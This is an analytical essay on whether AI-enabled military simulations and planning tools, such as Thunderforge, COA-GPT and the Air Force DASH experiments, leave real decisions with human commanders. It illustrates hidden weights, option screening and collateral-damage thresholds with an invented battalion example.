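# Do decision-support simulations leave the final decision with human commanders?

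## How simulations enter a commander's decision

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers estimates, options or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Many include a combat simulation, a computer model that plays out a military action under stated assumptions and estimates results such as losses, time and supplies used. Staffs use these estimates to compare plans. Armed forces that adopt such tools say that a human commander still makes the decision. In *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), a U.S. Air Force notice about the first use of a new simulation environment, officials described a system that keeps "human judgment central to planning and adjudication".

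The principle that commanders make the final decision is hard to check. Commanders rarely walk the ground before choosing a plan, and they cannot observe future losses. If a model supplies most of their information, they may have full authority over a choice whose terms the model has set. How much the model shapes the choice depends partly on when it enters the planning process.

### One battalion plan, from mission to order

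Armies plan in standard steps. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) lists seven for the US Army: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of those courses by wargaming, comparison, approval, and production of the order. A course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff develops and compares before the commander chooses. The Norwegian, British and NATO processes divide the work differently but include much the same tasks, as the side-by-side comparison in *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2020) shows. The Norwegian army's process can take a few hours or several weeks.

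For example, a brigade might order a battalion to seize a road junction by nightfall, which is ten hours away. An enemy company holds the junction and has laid a minefield across the main road.

The staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the brigade commander wants, why, and what stands in the way. Software can help analyse the terrain at this stage by suggesting routes, travel times and positions that overlook the junction. A combat simulation is of little use yet because there is no plan to play out. In the Norwegian process, the step ends with a decision by the commander, who approves a restated mission, a risk analysis and a list of the information that he or she most needs. So the commander has some say over what counts as a good plan before any simulation has run.

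Next the staff sketches courses of action. In "Road", the battalion goes straight up the main road while engineers clear a lane through the mines. In "Forest", it takes a logging track and reaches the junction from the flank. The staff soon drops a third idea, landing a company by helicopter, because the brigade has no helicopters to lend. Kase and colleagues describe this as screening, in which the staff drops courses that do not fit the available time, space and resources. The staff can also use a simulation here as a rough trial. The planners run the first two hours of a sketch, find that one company arrives forty minutes before the other, and redraw it. They do not have to tell the commander about the sketches that failed.

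Wargaming is the main point of entry. A wargame is an exercise in which people make the decisions of opposing sides and rules, umpires or a simulation determine the results. Done by hand, it means officers around a map, moving pieces and arguing about what the enemy would do next. With a simulation, the staff enters orders for each unit and the computer advances the clock in small steps. At each step it moves the units as fast as the terrain allows, works out who can see and hit whom, subtracts losses, fuel and ammunition, and goes on. Someone also has to give the enemy a plan, and the results hold only against that plan. Suppose that the two runs return these (invented) figures:

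| | Road | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to take the junction | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Vehicles lost | 9, mostly engineers' | 4 |
| Fuel used | 11,000 litres | 19,000 litres |

In the comparison step, the staff can put the figures above straight into its table of courses. Some software also ranks the courses. Seehuus and colleagues mention one such system, by Schubert and colleagues, which simulates many variations of a plan and suggests the best. But a ranking needs a rule for weighing vehicles, time and fuel against each other. Leaving fuel aside, the score could be vehicles lost plus *w* times the hours taken, where *w* is the number of vehicles that an hour's delay is worth and the lower score wins. Road then scores 9 + 5*w* and Forest 4 + 8*w*. If an hour is worth one vehicle, Forest wins by 12 to 14. If an hour is worth two, Road wins by 19 to 20. The order flips at *w* = 5/3,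 although the simulated battles are the same. How much an hour matters depends on what the brigade is waiting for, which is for the commander to judge. If the commander receives only the ranking, someone else has already made that judgment by choosing *w*.

The staff then gives a decision briefing and recommends a course of action. By this point, the simulation's output has usually been reduced to a line or a chart. In one such brief, cadets who tried SWAP, a Norwegian planning prototype, wrote that a course "will lead to" the highest losses of engineers, "based on simulation". Their statement gave no range for the losses and did not mention the simulation's assumptions about the enemy. The commander may accept the recommendation, change it, pick another course or send the staff back to work.

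Once the commander has chosen a course of action, planners can use a simulation again to test the details of the order, such as whether the artillery will run short or whether two columns will need the same bridge at the same hour. Seehuus and colleagues report that cadets at the Norwegian Military Academy have used simulation mainly in this way, spending 10 to 12 hours wargaming a course they had already selected. This use influences the decision much less than a run that helps to pick the course. Revision continues during the operation, so planners may run the simulation again when the plan starts to fail.

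### Four kinds of model and what the commander sees

People often use "simulation" loosely for quite different tools, and the differences matter to anyone who has to judge the output.

A combat simulation calculates results from rules about movement, detection and fire. The US Army's best-known example is OneSAF, which represents soldiers, tanks and helicopters individually or as whole units. Kase and colleagues call it costly to set up and hard to use, and say that the Army uses it mainly for training. The commander sees symbols moving across a map, with running counts of losses and supplies, and can ask for another run with a different assumption. Knowing whether to trust the counts requires validation, which means testing whether a model represents the real world well enough for a particular use. Seehuus and colleagues say that they had not thoroughly validated the models in their own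 prototype, and that nobody should use those models for decision support until someone does.

A wargame with human players, by contrast, gives the commander an account of what an intelligent opponent tried and why. It follows only one path through the battle, and other players might have taken another. Wargames and simulations are often combined. At the Air Force's March 2026 event, which lasted two weeks, more than 150 participants played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. People made the decisions, and simulation helped adjudicate the outcomes.

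A machine-learning predictor can estimate an outcome without playing out the battle. Its developers fit it to past cases, real or simulated, and it returns an estimate such as a 70 per cent chance that the crossing succeeds, or six vehicles likely to break down. The commander often sees only the number, with no account of how events would lead to it. Kase and colleagues propose a partial remedy, an on-screen decision tree that shows the calculated risk and reward of a few key choices and where each lies on the terrain. They also point out that AI systems succeeded at chess and Go with the whole board in view, while an enemy in war hides things and deceives, which makes risk and reward harder to estimate.

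A language model that drafts plans produces text and, with the right software, map graphics. The Army's experimental version is COA-GPT. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". A draft can look like finished staff work even if neither a person nor a program has calculated the fuel it requires, so a commander would want to know whether a simulation has tested it.

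Seehuus and colleagues offer a second way to sort these tools, by how much of the work the software does. A passive system supplies data and pictures, such as a map of travel times to the junction, and the user designs the plan. An active system produces a solution, as when software generates Road and Forest and ranks Forest first. A cooperative system proposes solutions that the user can modify. The same software is cooperative if the staff can redraw Forest and run it again in the time available.

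### Terms for relying on a machine

The argument over these tools depends on a few terms, all of which the battalion example can illustrate. Suppose the software has ranked Forest first.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as when a commander follows the software's recommendation to send tanks down a logging track although a patrol has just reported it flooded. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no advice came, such as when nobody scouts a ridge because the software raised no alert about it.

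*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative. An example is a commander who rejects fuel estimates that have proved right in ten exercises and relies on a guess instead.

*Calibrated reliance* means relying on advice as much as its actual accuracy in the current conditions justifies. The staff might accept the fuel figures, which exercises have confirmed, but treat the loss figures as a rough guide because nobody has checked them against this kind of fighting. This requires a record of accuracy, which doesn't exist for many predictions about combat.

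*Human in the loop* means that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. In *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI "Data Minutes" for Multi-Domain Missions*, Siegel attributes a similar definition to Eric Jensen, a former special counsel at the Pentagon. The battalion's companies do not move until the commander approves the order.

*Meaningful human judgement* is a decision by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different answer from the machine's. This is a stricter standard than having a human in the loop, since a commander with thirty seconds and one option on the screen is still in the loop. The battalion commander exercises meaningful judgement if he or she can see both courses and the assumptions behind them, has time to question the staff, and is free to choose Road.

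### What the US military is fielding

Building a simulation scenario has traditionally been slow, specialist work, which kept simulation out of most hurried planning. Current projects try to remove that obstacle with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a chain of tasks with other software.

The most prominent example is Thunderforge, an AI prototype for military planning. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. The US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe were to use it first. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted the unit's plan to combine large language models, "AI-driven simulations, and interactive agent-based wargaming". The solicitation, as excerpted in Defense Daily, called for faster joint planning "while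 maintaining rigor and human judgment". By June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to try the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

Evidence about its current use is thinner. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (6 October 2026) relays a Breaking Defense account that the technology is in use across both commands and that agents build in hours a scenario that used to take weeks. It adds that planning teams in an independent test finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The item does not name the tester, and also describes a new Scale AI eBook. The sponsored page for that eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, presents the same percentage as a saving in "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis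 is one step of seven, and in the battalion's case it came before there was any plan to simulate, so the figure is weak evidence on whether simulated results improve a commander's choice. Scale AI's larger promise is still an aim. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that agents "will be designed to run" thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action.

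The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out the official framework in an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January. The memorandum launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and called for the units that will take over their products to give a first demonstration within six months. One project, Agent Network, covers "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and tie it more closely to development and operations. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the projects, lists both on its website in the same words as the memorandum.

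*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the head of that office gave Congress in May, describes Ender's Foundry as a simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics, using data from live exercises. This is only loosely related to a commander's choice between two plans. Agent Network, which Indo-Pacific Command helps to lead, is more closely related. Stanley also reported that his office and European Command were developing an "agentic" initiative for decision-making. Thunderforge may well feed into this work, since it involves the same two headquarters, but neither the strategy nor Stanley's statement mentions it.

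Under the strategy, the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." and have new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The department will track deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but the memorandum sets no measure of how often a model's predictions come true or how often commanders reject the model's advice.

Fore (2026) reported in August, in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*, that Code Metal had won an $80 million contract to modernise WarMatrix, the Air Force's wargaming environment, and add AI to it. The work is expected to let planners finish in days analyses that once took months, but it has not yet done so. Code Metal's chief executive told Fore that the company would keep the underlying "decades of validated code" and make it accessible to soldiers and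 AI.

### Three answers

One view is that commanders make the decision because they have the authority to refuse the advice and must answer for the outcome. Another is that the model shapes the decision first, because it influences which options, figures and assumptions commanders consider. A third is that rules and working practices can let commanders exercise real judgement if they secure the time, knowledge and freedom to overrule the model.

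## First view: the commander still decides

This view rests on the rule that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The U.S. Army's command and control doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), says commanders may let others act for them, but "they still retain overall accountability for the actions of their commands". NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, *AJP-3*, says commanders should control their subordinates as little as the mission allows "while retaining responsibility for their actions". The British Army's *Mission Command and Command Responsibility* says leaders delegate authority while "holding legal responsibility for its subsequent interpretation and enactment". If commanders remain responsible even when a trained officer acts for them, they presumably remain responsible when a program supplies a forecast.

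NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which Britain's chiefs of staff also issued, places simulations under "operational analysis", along with mathematical models and statistics. It treats their results as trends that "are only one factor to be considered". Wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action. The commander chooses by weighing the staff's recommendations against a "personal estimate, experience and judgement", and may accept a course, change it, merge it with another or order a new one.

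Well before that choice, under the same doctrine, the commander also tells the staff which enemy actions to consider, sets the criteria for comparing courses of action, and reviews the draft courses before the staff works them out in detail. The decision briefing includes the assumptions behind the courses, so the Norwegian cadets' brief would have fallen short because it left out the simulation's assumptions about the enemy.

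In the battalion's case, these rules give the commander a claim to set *w*, the weight on delay, though not a conclusive one. NATO wants staffs to apply the same weights to every course of action, but its passage on comparison doesn't say who picks them.

### The argument from staff estimates

The case for this view runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders have always decided on staff estimates that they could not check in full.
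2. A simulation's output is another estimate of this kind.
3. The commander sets the aim, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and may reject every option.
4. The commander answers for the result.

On this reasoning, a simulation may improve or worsen the advice, but the same person makes the decision.

The historical claim is easy to accept, since a battalion commander doesn't personally count the fuel trucks or measure the logging track. The U.S. Army considers willingness to act on "imperfect information" critical to decision making, and tells commanders to accept that they can never eliminate uncertainty.

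Its doctrine also suggests a division of labour. Movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects belong to the "science of war", which staffs can reduce to numbers and tables. Leadership and uncertainty about the enemy belong to the "art of war", where good commanders put most of their attention. A simulation would then do the calculations and leave the commander free for the rest. This works well for the 19,000 litres of fuel that Forest needs, but less well for the four vehicles it loses, because that figure combines weapons data with a guess about what the enemy will do. The guess is part of the art of war, but a briefing slide shows the loss figure in the same way as the fuel figure.

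In June 1966, Captain William Carpenter set aside a calculated safety rule in Vietnam. A North Vietnamese force, estimated at a battalion, had surrounded his company near Dak To, and the only aircraft available carried napalm. Carpenter judged that a strike at the standard safe distance would not stop the attack, so he had the pilots aim at the smoke marking his own position, expecting the napalm to splash forward onto the enemy. The strike broke the attack and saved the company. The U.S. Army tells the story as an example of judgement based on experience. The Army chose it because it ended well, so it shows that officers can overrule a calculated rule but not how often they are right to do so.

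Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) defend human command on broader grounds in *AI Command and Staff*, calling it "a fundamentally human art, enabled and supported by science". They accept that machines may help staff officers with the science, but argue that good commanders understand their troops' morale and abilities through a bond that no tool can reproduce. They also fear that uncritical use of AI will weaken this art. They therefore share the first view that commanders should decide, but are much less sure that commanders will continue to do so.

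The last premise, that the commander answers for the result, does not show that the commander chose the plan. Under U.S. Army doctrine, commanders are accountable for their subordinates' failures as well as their own decisions, so they answer for many choices they did not make. At most, this accountability gives them a strong reason to examine the advice closely. The argument has to depend on their power to refuse the advice, and on whether a simulation resembles the advice they are used to refusing.

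### Testing more plans

Supporters also argue that simulation gives commanders more to choose from. NATO wants staffs to wargame each of their own courses of action against both the enemy's most likely plan and the most dangerous one, but acknowledges that this can take a lot of time and people. With two courses and two enemy plans, the battalion's staff would have to wargame four battles. Norwegian cadets took at least ten hours to wargame a single course by simulation, and the battalion has only ten hours until nightfall. Faster tools could let the staff wargame all four battles in that time.

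Suppose that the staff has such a tool and adds a second enemy plan, in which another company comes up to ambush the logging track. The runs return these figures (invented, like the earlier ones):

| | Enemy only holds the junction | Enemy also ambushes the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 5 hours, 9 vehicles lost | 5 hours, 9 vehicles lost |
| Forest | 8 hours, 4 vehicles lost | 11 hours, 13 vehicles lost |

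Forest now looks like a gamble, though it had seemed the cautious choice. If *p* is the probability of an ambush, average losses on Forest are 4 + 9*p* vehicles, which is fewer than Road's nine as long as *p* is below 5/9. If the intelligence officer puts *p* at one in four, Forest's average loss is 6.25 vehicles, still fewer than Road's. But Forest also has a one-in-four chance of taking 11 hours and missing the nightfall deadline, and more runs won't settle whether the brigade can accept that risk. The commander has to judge that or ask the brigade. He or she might also think of a new plan, such as sending a platoon ahead to search the track.

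This case best supports the first view because the commander ends up with a clearer question and an extra option. NATO similarly describes wargaming as a way to find and correct weaknesses in a plan and to help the commander picture the operation. A commander relying on intuition alone could easily have missed the ambush, and the U.S. Army warns commanders who decide by intuition to watch for their own biases and for differences between the present situation and the ones they remember.

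Scale AI aims for thousands of runs overnight, far more than four battles, but more runs do not necessarily give the commander more options. One of NATO's tests for a course of action is whether it differs enough from the others to have clear advantages and disadvantages of its own. By that test, a thousand versions of Road with different start times would count as one option.

The runs can also expose only dangers that a person or program has put into them. If nobody had entered an ambush, Forest would still look safe. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a related failure with a language model. In a July 2025 exercise, Army strategists in training used the model to help draft policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left out Taiwan and the model never prompted them to consider it, but the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such models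 cannot reason their way to something new. But the students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise seems to me at least as good an argument for having an experienced outsider in the room.

### How far a simulation resembles a staff officer

When a logistics officer says that Forest will need 19,000 litres, the commander can ask where the figure came from and how sure she is. She may also mention, unprompted, that the track turns to mud after rain. With a simulation, the commander can order another run on wet ground. In one way this is better than questioning an officer, who may be too proud to revise her first answer, but someone has to think of the rain before ordering the run.

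Unprompted warnings are important in the U.S. Army's account of risk. Several seemingly unrelated decisions can together increase the danger in ways that a commander misses but a subordinate carrying them out notices. The Army therefore makes subordinates responsible for keeping higher levels informed. A simulation gives no equivalent warning unless its designers anticipated the problem.

Explanation tools, such as the decision tree that Kase and colleagues propose, supply part of what is missing. But if nobody had built ambushes into the model, these tools would not reveal that the simulated enemy never lays them. An analyst who knows the model could point this out at once. NATO's doctrine provides for such analysts, but they agree the scope of the analysis with the wargame's coordinator and the head of the planning group, not with the commander. The doctrine also does not require operational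 analysis for wargaming. For the comparison with a staff officer to hold, the analyst would need to be at the decision briefing, or at least reachable during it.

Reputation is a harder case. When General Matthew Ridgway took over the Eighth Army in Korea, he wanted to call on every commander in his battle area and "look into his face and the faces of his men". He wrote that he could not decide whether to stand or attack until he had done this. The U.S. Army reprints the passage as a good example of how to assume command. Nobody can size up a program this way, but a staff could log every forecast a simulation makes and compare it with what happened. Nobody seems to have done that for Ridgway's readings of faces, so in principle a model could have a better documented reputation than any officer. However, the log would have to cover the same version of the software and similar fighting. Under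 the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models, a commander who relied on such models might have to start a new log several times a year.

A staff officer may also share the danger or know the people who face it, though many work far from the fighting. Wilcox and Metcalf write that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating the outcome as if it affected them personally. This encourages care but does not guarantee accuracy. An officer who will ride in the lead vehicle may favour Forest for that reason alone. A model has nothing at stake, but the officer who presents its figures can have a great deal at stake, provided he or she has checked the assumptions and is willing to defend the result as a personal estimate. In another War College game that month, a language model's plan overlooked resource limits, and nobody took ownership of the estimate. One player defended the plan by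 saying, "The machine said it was okay."

Officers tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion is worth having. But if the battalion and the brigade use the same simulation, its errors will affect both headquarters, even with a good analyst and a conscientious staff, and the commander will learn very little from their agreement.

I think the comparison holds for estimates such as fuel and travel time, which people can check in exercises. It also holds for riskier estimates when someone present can explain and defend them, but not when the staff passes on a figure that nobody there could have produced or challenged.

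### Time, knowledge and freedom to refuse

The first view therefore rests on several assumptions about the commander's situation, including that there is enough time. Forest takes eight hours even if all goes well, so the battalion has to move within two hours to arrive by nightfall. If each of the four runs takes 20 minutes, only 40 of those 120 minutes are left for the briefing, questions and orders. The commander still has the right to order another plan, but having the staff develop one may leave too little time to use Forest.

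Doctrine allows for time pressure. In an emergency, NATO has the commander direct the staff to develop a single course of action. The commander then decides only whether to go ahead with it, instead of choosing among several. The U.S. Army also has a method that saves time, in which the commander decides quickly from experience and the staff then checks that the decision is feasible. A simulation could help with that check, and it would have less chance to influence the decision because the commander would already have made it.

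Commanders also need to know what the simulation leaves out, and they need some information that has not passed through it, such as a patrol report on the logging track or the opinion of the company commander who has to drive down it. NATO wants commanders to seek their subordinates' advice, especially when planning time is short.

Of the first view's assumptions, doctrine most clearly supports the commander's freedom to refuse, but a formal right may not be enough. If a commander rejects Forest, takes the road and loses nine vehicles, an inquiry can compare that loss with the four the simulation predicted for Forest, but not with what would really have happened there. A commander who expects that comparison may find it safer to follow the software. Accountability would then push commanders towards the software's answer, which is the opposite of its role in the first view. NATO does ask commanders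 to explain their choice and the risks they accept when they make it, so an officer who had overruled a forecast could at least point to those reasons afterwards.

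## Second view: the model shapes the decision before the commander sees it

Supporters of the second view accept that the commander makes the final decision, but argue that there may be little left to choose by then. A commander can reject only the plans presented at the briefing. The battalion commander may reject both the Road and Forest plans, with full authority to do so, and never learn that the software dropped a better plan an hour earlier.

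The argument starts from the claim, in a 2022 E-International Relations essay, that "decisions are process outputs." If a cook uses chilli powder instead of nutmeg, the diner gets a different meal. The diner can still send it back, but has much less control over the meal than the person who chooses the ingredients.

The essay's military example is the decision point, a place and time at which planners expect the commander to have to choose. Staffs often list the possible responses in advance. For the battalion, one decision point might be the fork where the logging track leaves the main road, and the staff's plan might be to choose Forest if the track is dry and Road if it has flooded. The commander does decide at the fork, but between two options that the staff wrote the night before. If software monitors the reports and signals that the moment has come, it also influences when the commander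 decides.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same point about current military AI in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, where they write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". On its own, this is close to a truism, since any way of planning influences the plan. That influence is worrying when it narrows the choice in a way that the commander can't see or undo.

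### Which options reach the commander

Suppose the battalion's software builds plans from a road database that was last updated before foresters cut the logging track. It returns ten plans that all use the main road but differ in timing and in which company leads. No one overrules the commander, who picks the best of the ten, but Forest was never an option. A discard rule can also remove options. If the developers set the software to drop any plan that loses more than eight vehicles in a first run, the commander won't see Road either.

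*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes tools that improve a commander's picture of the battlefield from those, such as Thunderforge, that suggest courses of action and so reshape the choice. The US Air Force has tested the second kind in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, in 2025, a headquarters staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Headlines reported this as "400 times faster", which is the difference in time per plan. Not all the plans would have worked, and Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) and other reporters that a human would have to check them for the foreseeable future. That check catches bad plans on the list but does not add good plans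 that the tools left out.

The third experiment gives the best evidence against this worry. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute and 97 per cent of them were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The comparison somewhat favours the machines because, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) makes clear, it sets the best of several tools against ordinary human performance in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. Still, a human staff that offers three plans at the 48 per cent rate gives its commander, on average, fewer than two that work, so automation could easily widen the choice. But the viability figure doesn't measure whether the machine's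 plans differed from one another in ways that would matter to a commander.

An early suggestion can also affect the plans that people come up with themselves. Smith, McCoy and Layton tested three versions of a flight-planning tool on 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan routes. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), they report that an early suggestion from the computer influenced how people assessed the situation and the alternatives. In cases that the software handled badly, the suggestion could push them strongly towards a poor decision. Yet Hayes, Larson and Ravinder point out that the same tool improved users' average performance. Airline routing is very different from combat, but these findings complicate both views, because a tool can help most of the time and still do harm in the unusual cases where a commander's own judgement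 matters most.

### Which results count

In *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a lesson from Marine Corps University, a commander names his measures before the wargame begins. The measures for comparing the plans include tempo, risk, supply, political considerations and likely friendly casualties.

A simulation can fill in only some of those columns. It calculates losses and fuel, but probably not political effects. Suppose a clinic serving the whole district stands beside the junction, and Road would bring artillery fire close to it. Unless someone has built the clinic into the model, the comparison table lists five hours and nine vehicles for Road and mentions the clinic in a marginal note at best. The commander can still raise the clinic, but without a figure to compare with the others in the table.

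Measures can also overlap, so that one advantage counts twice. This is easy to miss, and it can decide the ranking.

### How hidden weights reverse a ranking

Suppose that the brigade also wants the battalion to push beyond the junction before dark. The staff adds a third plan, Split, which sends half the battalion up the road and half down the track. With the enemy only holding the junction, the simulation returns these figures (invented, as before):

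| | Vehicles lost | Hours to take the junction | Ground held beyond it at nightfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 9 | 5 | 5 km |
| Forest | 4 | 8 | 1 km |
| Split | 7 | 6.5 | 3 km |

Vehicles, hours and kilometres don't add up, so the software converts each column into points. The best plan in a column gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the other falls in proportion. Split's seven losses lie two-fifths of the way from nine to four, so they earn 40 points. The software then multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results:

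| | Points for losses | Points for time | Points for ground | Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20% | Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 | **60** |
| Forest | 100 | 0 | 0 | **60** | 40 |
| Split | 40 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 46 |

The first set of weights gives the order Forest, Split, Road, and the second reverses it. Forest ranks first only when losses count for more than half the total. A commander who sees only "1. Forest" cannot tell whether someone set the weight on losses at 60 per cent or at 51, or that anyone set it at all.

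Equal weights can still favor one option. With a third of the weight on each column, Road wins with 67 points to 47 for Split and 33 for Forest. A battalion that arrives early has more daylight in which to advance, so time and ground largely measure the same thing, and Road gets credit for its speed twice. Without the ground column, and with the other two weighted equally, Road and Forest tie at 50. Whoever added the ground column therefore put Road ahead of Forest, perhaps without noticing.

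No set of weights ranks Split first. If *a* is the share of the total weight given to losses, Road scores 100(1 − *a*), Forest scores 100*a* and Split scores 50 − 10*a*. At least one of Road and Forest always scores 50 or more, and Split reaches 50 only when *a* is zero and Road scores 100. Yet a commander could have good reasons to want Split. If the battalion can't fight tomorrow after losing more than eight vehicles, and the brigade needs the junction within seven hours, Split is the only plan that meets both limits. A weighted sum can't represent such limits, so letting the commander set the weights would not make Split rank first.

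The list of options also affects the scores. Suppose the staff adds a frontal attack across open fields that would lose 29 vehicles, take eight hours and gain one kilometre. It scores zero on everything and nobody would choose it. But it widens the range of losses, so Road's loss of nine vehicles now scores 80 points instead of zero. With the original weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, Road moves from last place to first with 88 points, ahead of Split with 73 and Forest with 60.

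Staffs had trouble with weighted scoring well before the current wave of AI. In the *Army Chemical Review*, Schropfer (2016), a US Army captain, compared two plans by their weighted ranks on four criteria, with the lower total winning. Plan A came first on the most important criterion, and Plan B came first on the other three. With weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the plans tied at 18, and the staff would recommend Plan A because it won on the most important criterion. When he cut the 6 to a 5, Plan B won, 16 to 17. Schropfer warned that commanders can't rely on the result alone, because most of the inputs are subjective.

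How results are displayed also matters. The simplest matrix in Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* adds up each plan's ranks, which hides the size of the gaps. If one plan loses four vehicles and the next loses five, they are one rank apart, and they would still be one rank apart if the second lost forty. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that framing effects of this general kind may undermine careful thought about a decision. One partial answer is a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the inputs can move before the recommendation changes. *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* (2010) proposed giving commanders one. For the battalion, it would be enough to state that Forest leads only if losses carry more than half the weight.

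### How pace cuts the time for doubt

In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours per problem, so in practice software has to sort them, which makes the hidden rules and weights matter even more.

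Faster planning can help the commander. If software drafts the plans in eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, the commander gains about a quarter of an hour for questions. But the brigade might give the battalion less time once it learns how fast the battalion can plan. The software might also update its ranking with every drone report, so that Forest ranks first at 10:00, Road at 10:10 and Forest again at 10:20. The staff would then still be questioning one recommendation when the next arrived.

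The International Committee of the Red Cross worries about this loss of time. In its comments on a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. It also discusses his warning about systems that merge many steps into one output. The user can then only approve or reject the result, which means deciding whether to trust the system. A staff that works through seven steps has at least seven chances to notice a mistake. The published DASH figures cover speed and the quality of plans but not how long anyone spent questioning them, so it is unclear how much doubt disappears.

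### When an estimate helps to settle who decides

Everyone in the battalion knows who the commander is. With air strikes, a model's output can help to determine even that.

Before a strike, US forces estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property, which they call collateral damage estimation. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Pentagon briefing, describes a method that combines computer modelling with weapons tests and observations from combat. The last of its five basic questions is whether the expected harm would be excessive, and whether the rules require a higher level of command to decide. Strikes whose estimated effects exceed preset thresholds count as "sensitive" and normally need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense. A later instruction, the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral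 Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), requires senior regional commanders to apply the method when judging whether a strike is proportionate.

In the campaign against Islamic State, an officer had to ask a superior before approving a strike likely to kill more than a set number of civilians, as Defense Daily explains. If the threshold was five, changing the estimate from four to six moved the decision to a superior, who might decide differently. People set these thresholds and can also change who has the authority to approve strikes. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had moved more of that authority from Central Command to the general running the war. But senior officials have to choose to change a threshold, whereas new population data might change an estimate without anyone meaning to change who decides.

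The estimates are rough. The 2009 briefing calls casualty estimation "not an exact science" and says the method leaves out weapon malfunctions and unknown passers-by. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old census figures.

After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel let mid-ranking officers approve strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a New York Times investigation that Dawn relayed. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that the high command approved a few strikes that risked about 100 civilians, and that the military often used a "crude statistical model" to assess the danger. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains that the model compared phone activity in a neighbourhood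 with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents had left, and that officers then assumed each building had emptied at the same rate.

In an invented example, a building housed 36 people before the war. If the model estimates that half the neighbourhood's residents have left, the estimate for the building is 18 people, and a mid-ranking officer may approve the strike. If it estimates that a third have left, the figure is 24, and the decision goes to a more senior officer. Phones also go silent in a power cut, which could lower the estimate and let a lower-ranking officer decide. The military tightened its rules from November 2023, and for low-level targets it halved the number of civilians a strike could put at risk.

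The estimate did not always change the decision. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a higher limit, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do as he saw best. A high estimate meant Gersten had to phone Austin, but Gersten still made the judgement. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch still saw value in requiring the call, because it forced a conversation about civilian deaths. The number could also help justify a strike. By Gersten's account, Central Command introduced preset limits after a lawyer blocked a strike on the Taliban leader in 2001, partly so that commanders could answer lawyers' objections. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, calling them neither effective nor useful.

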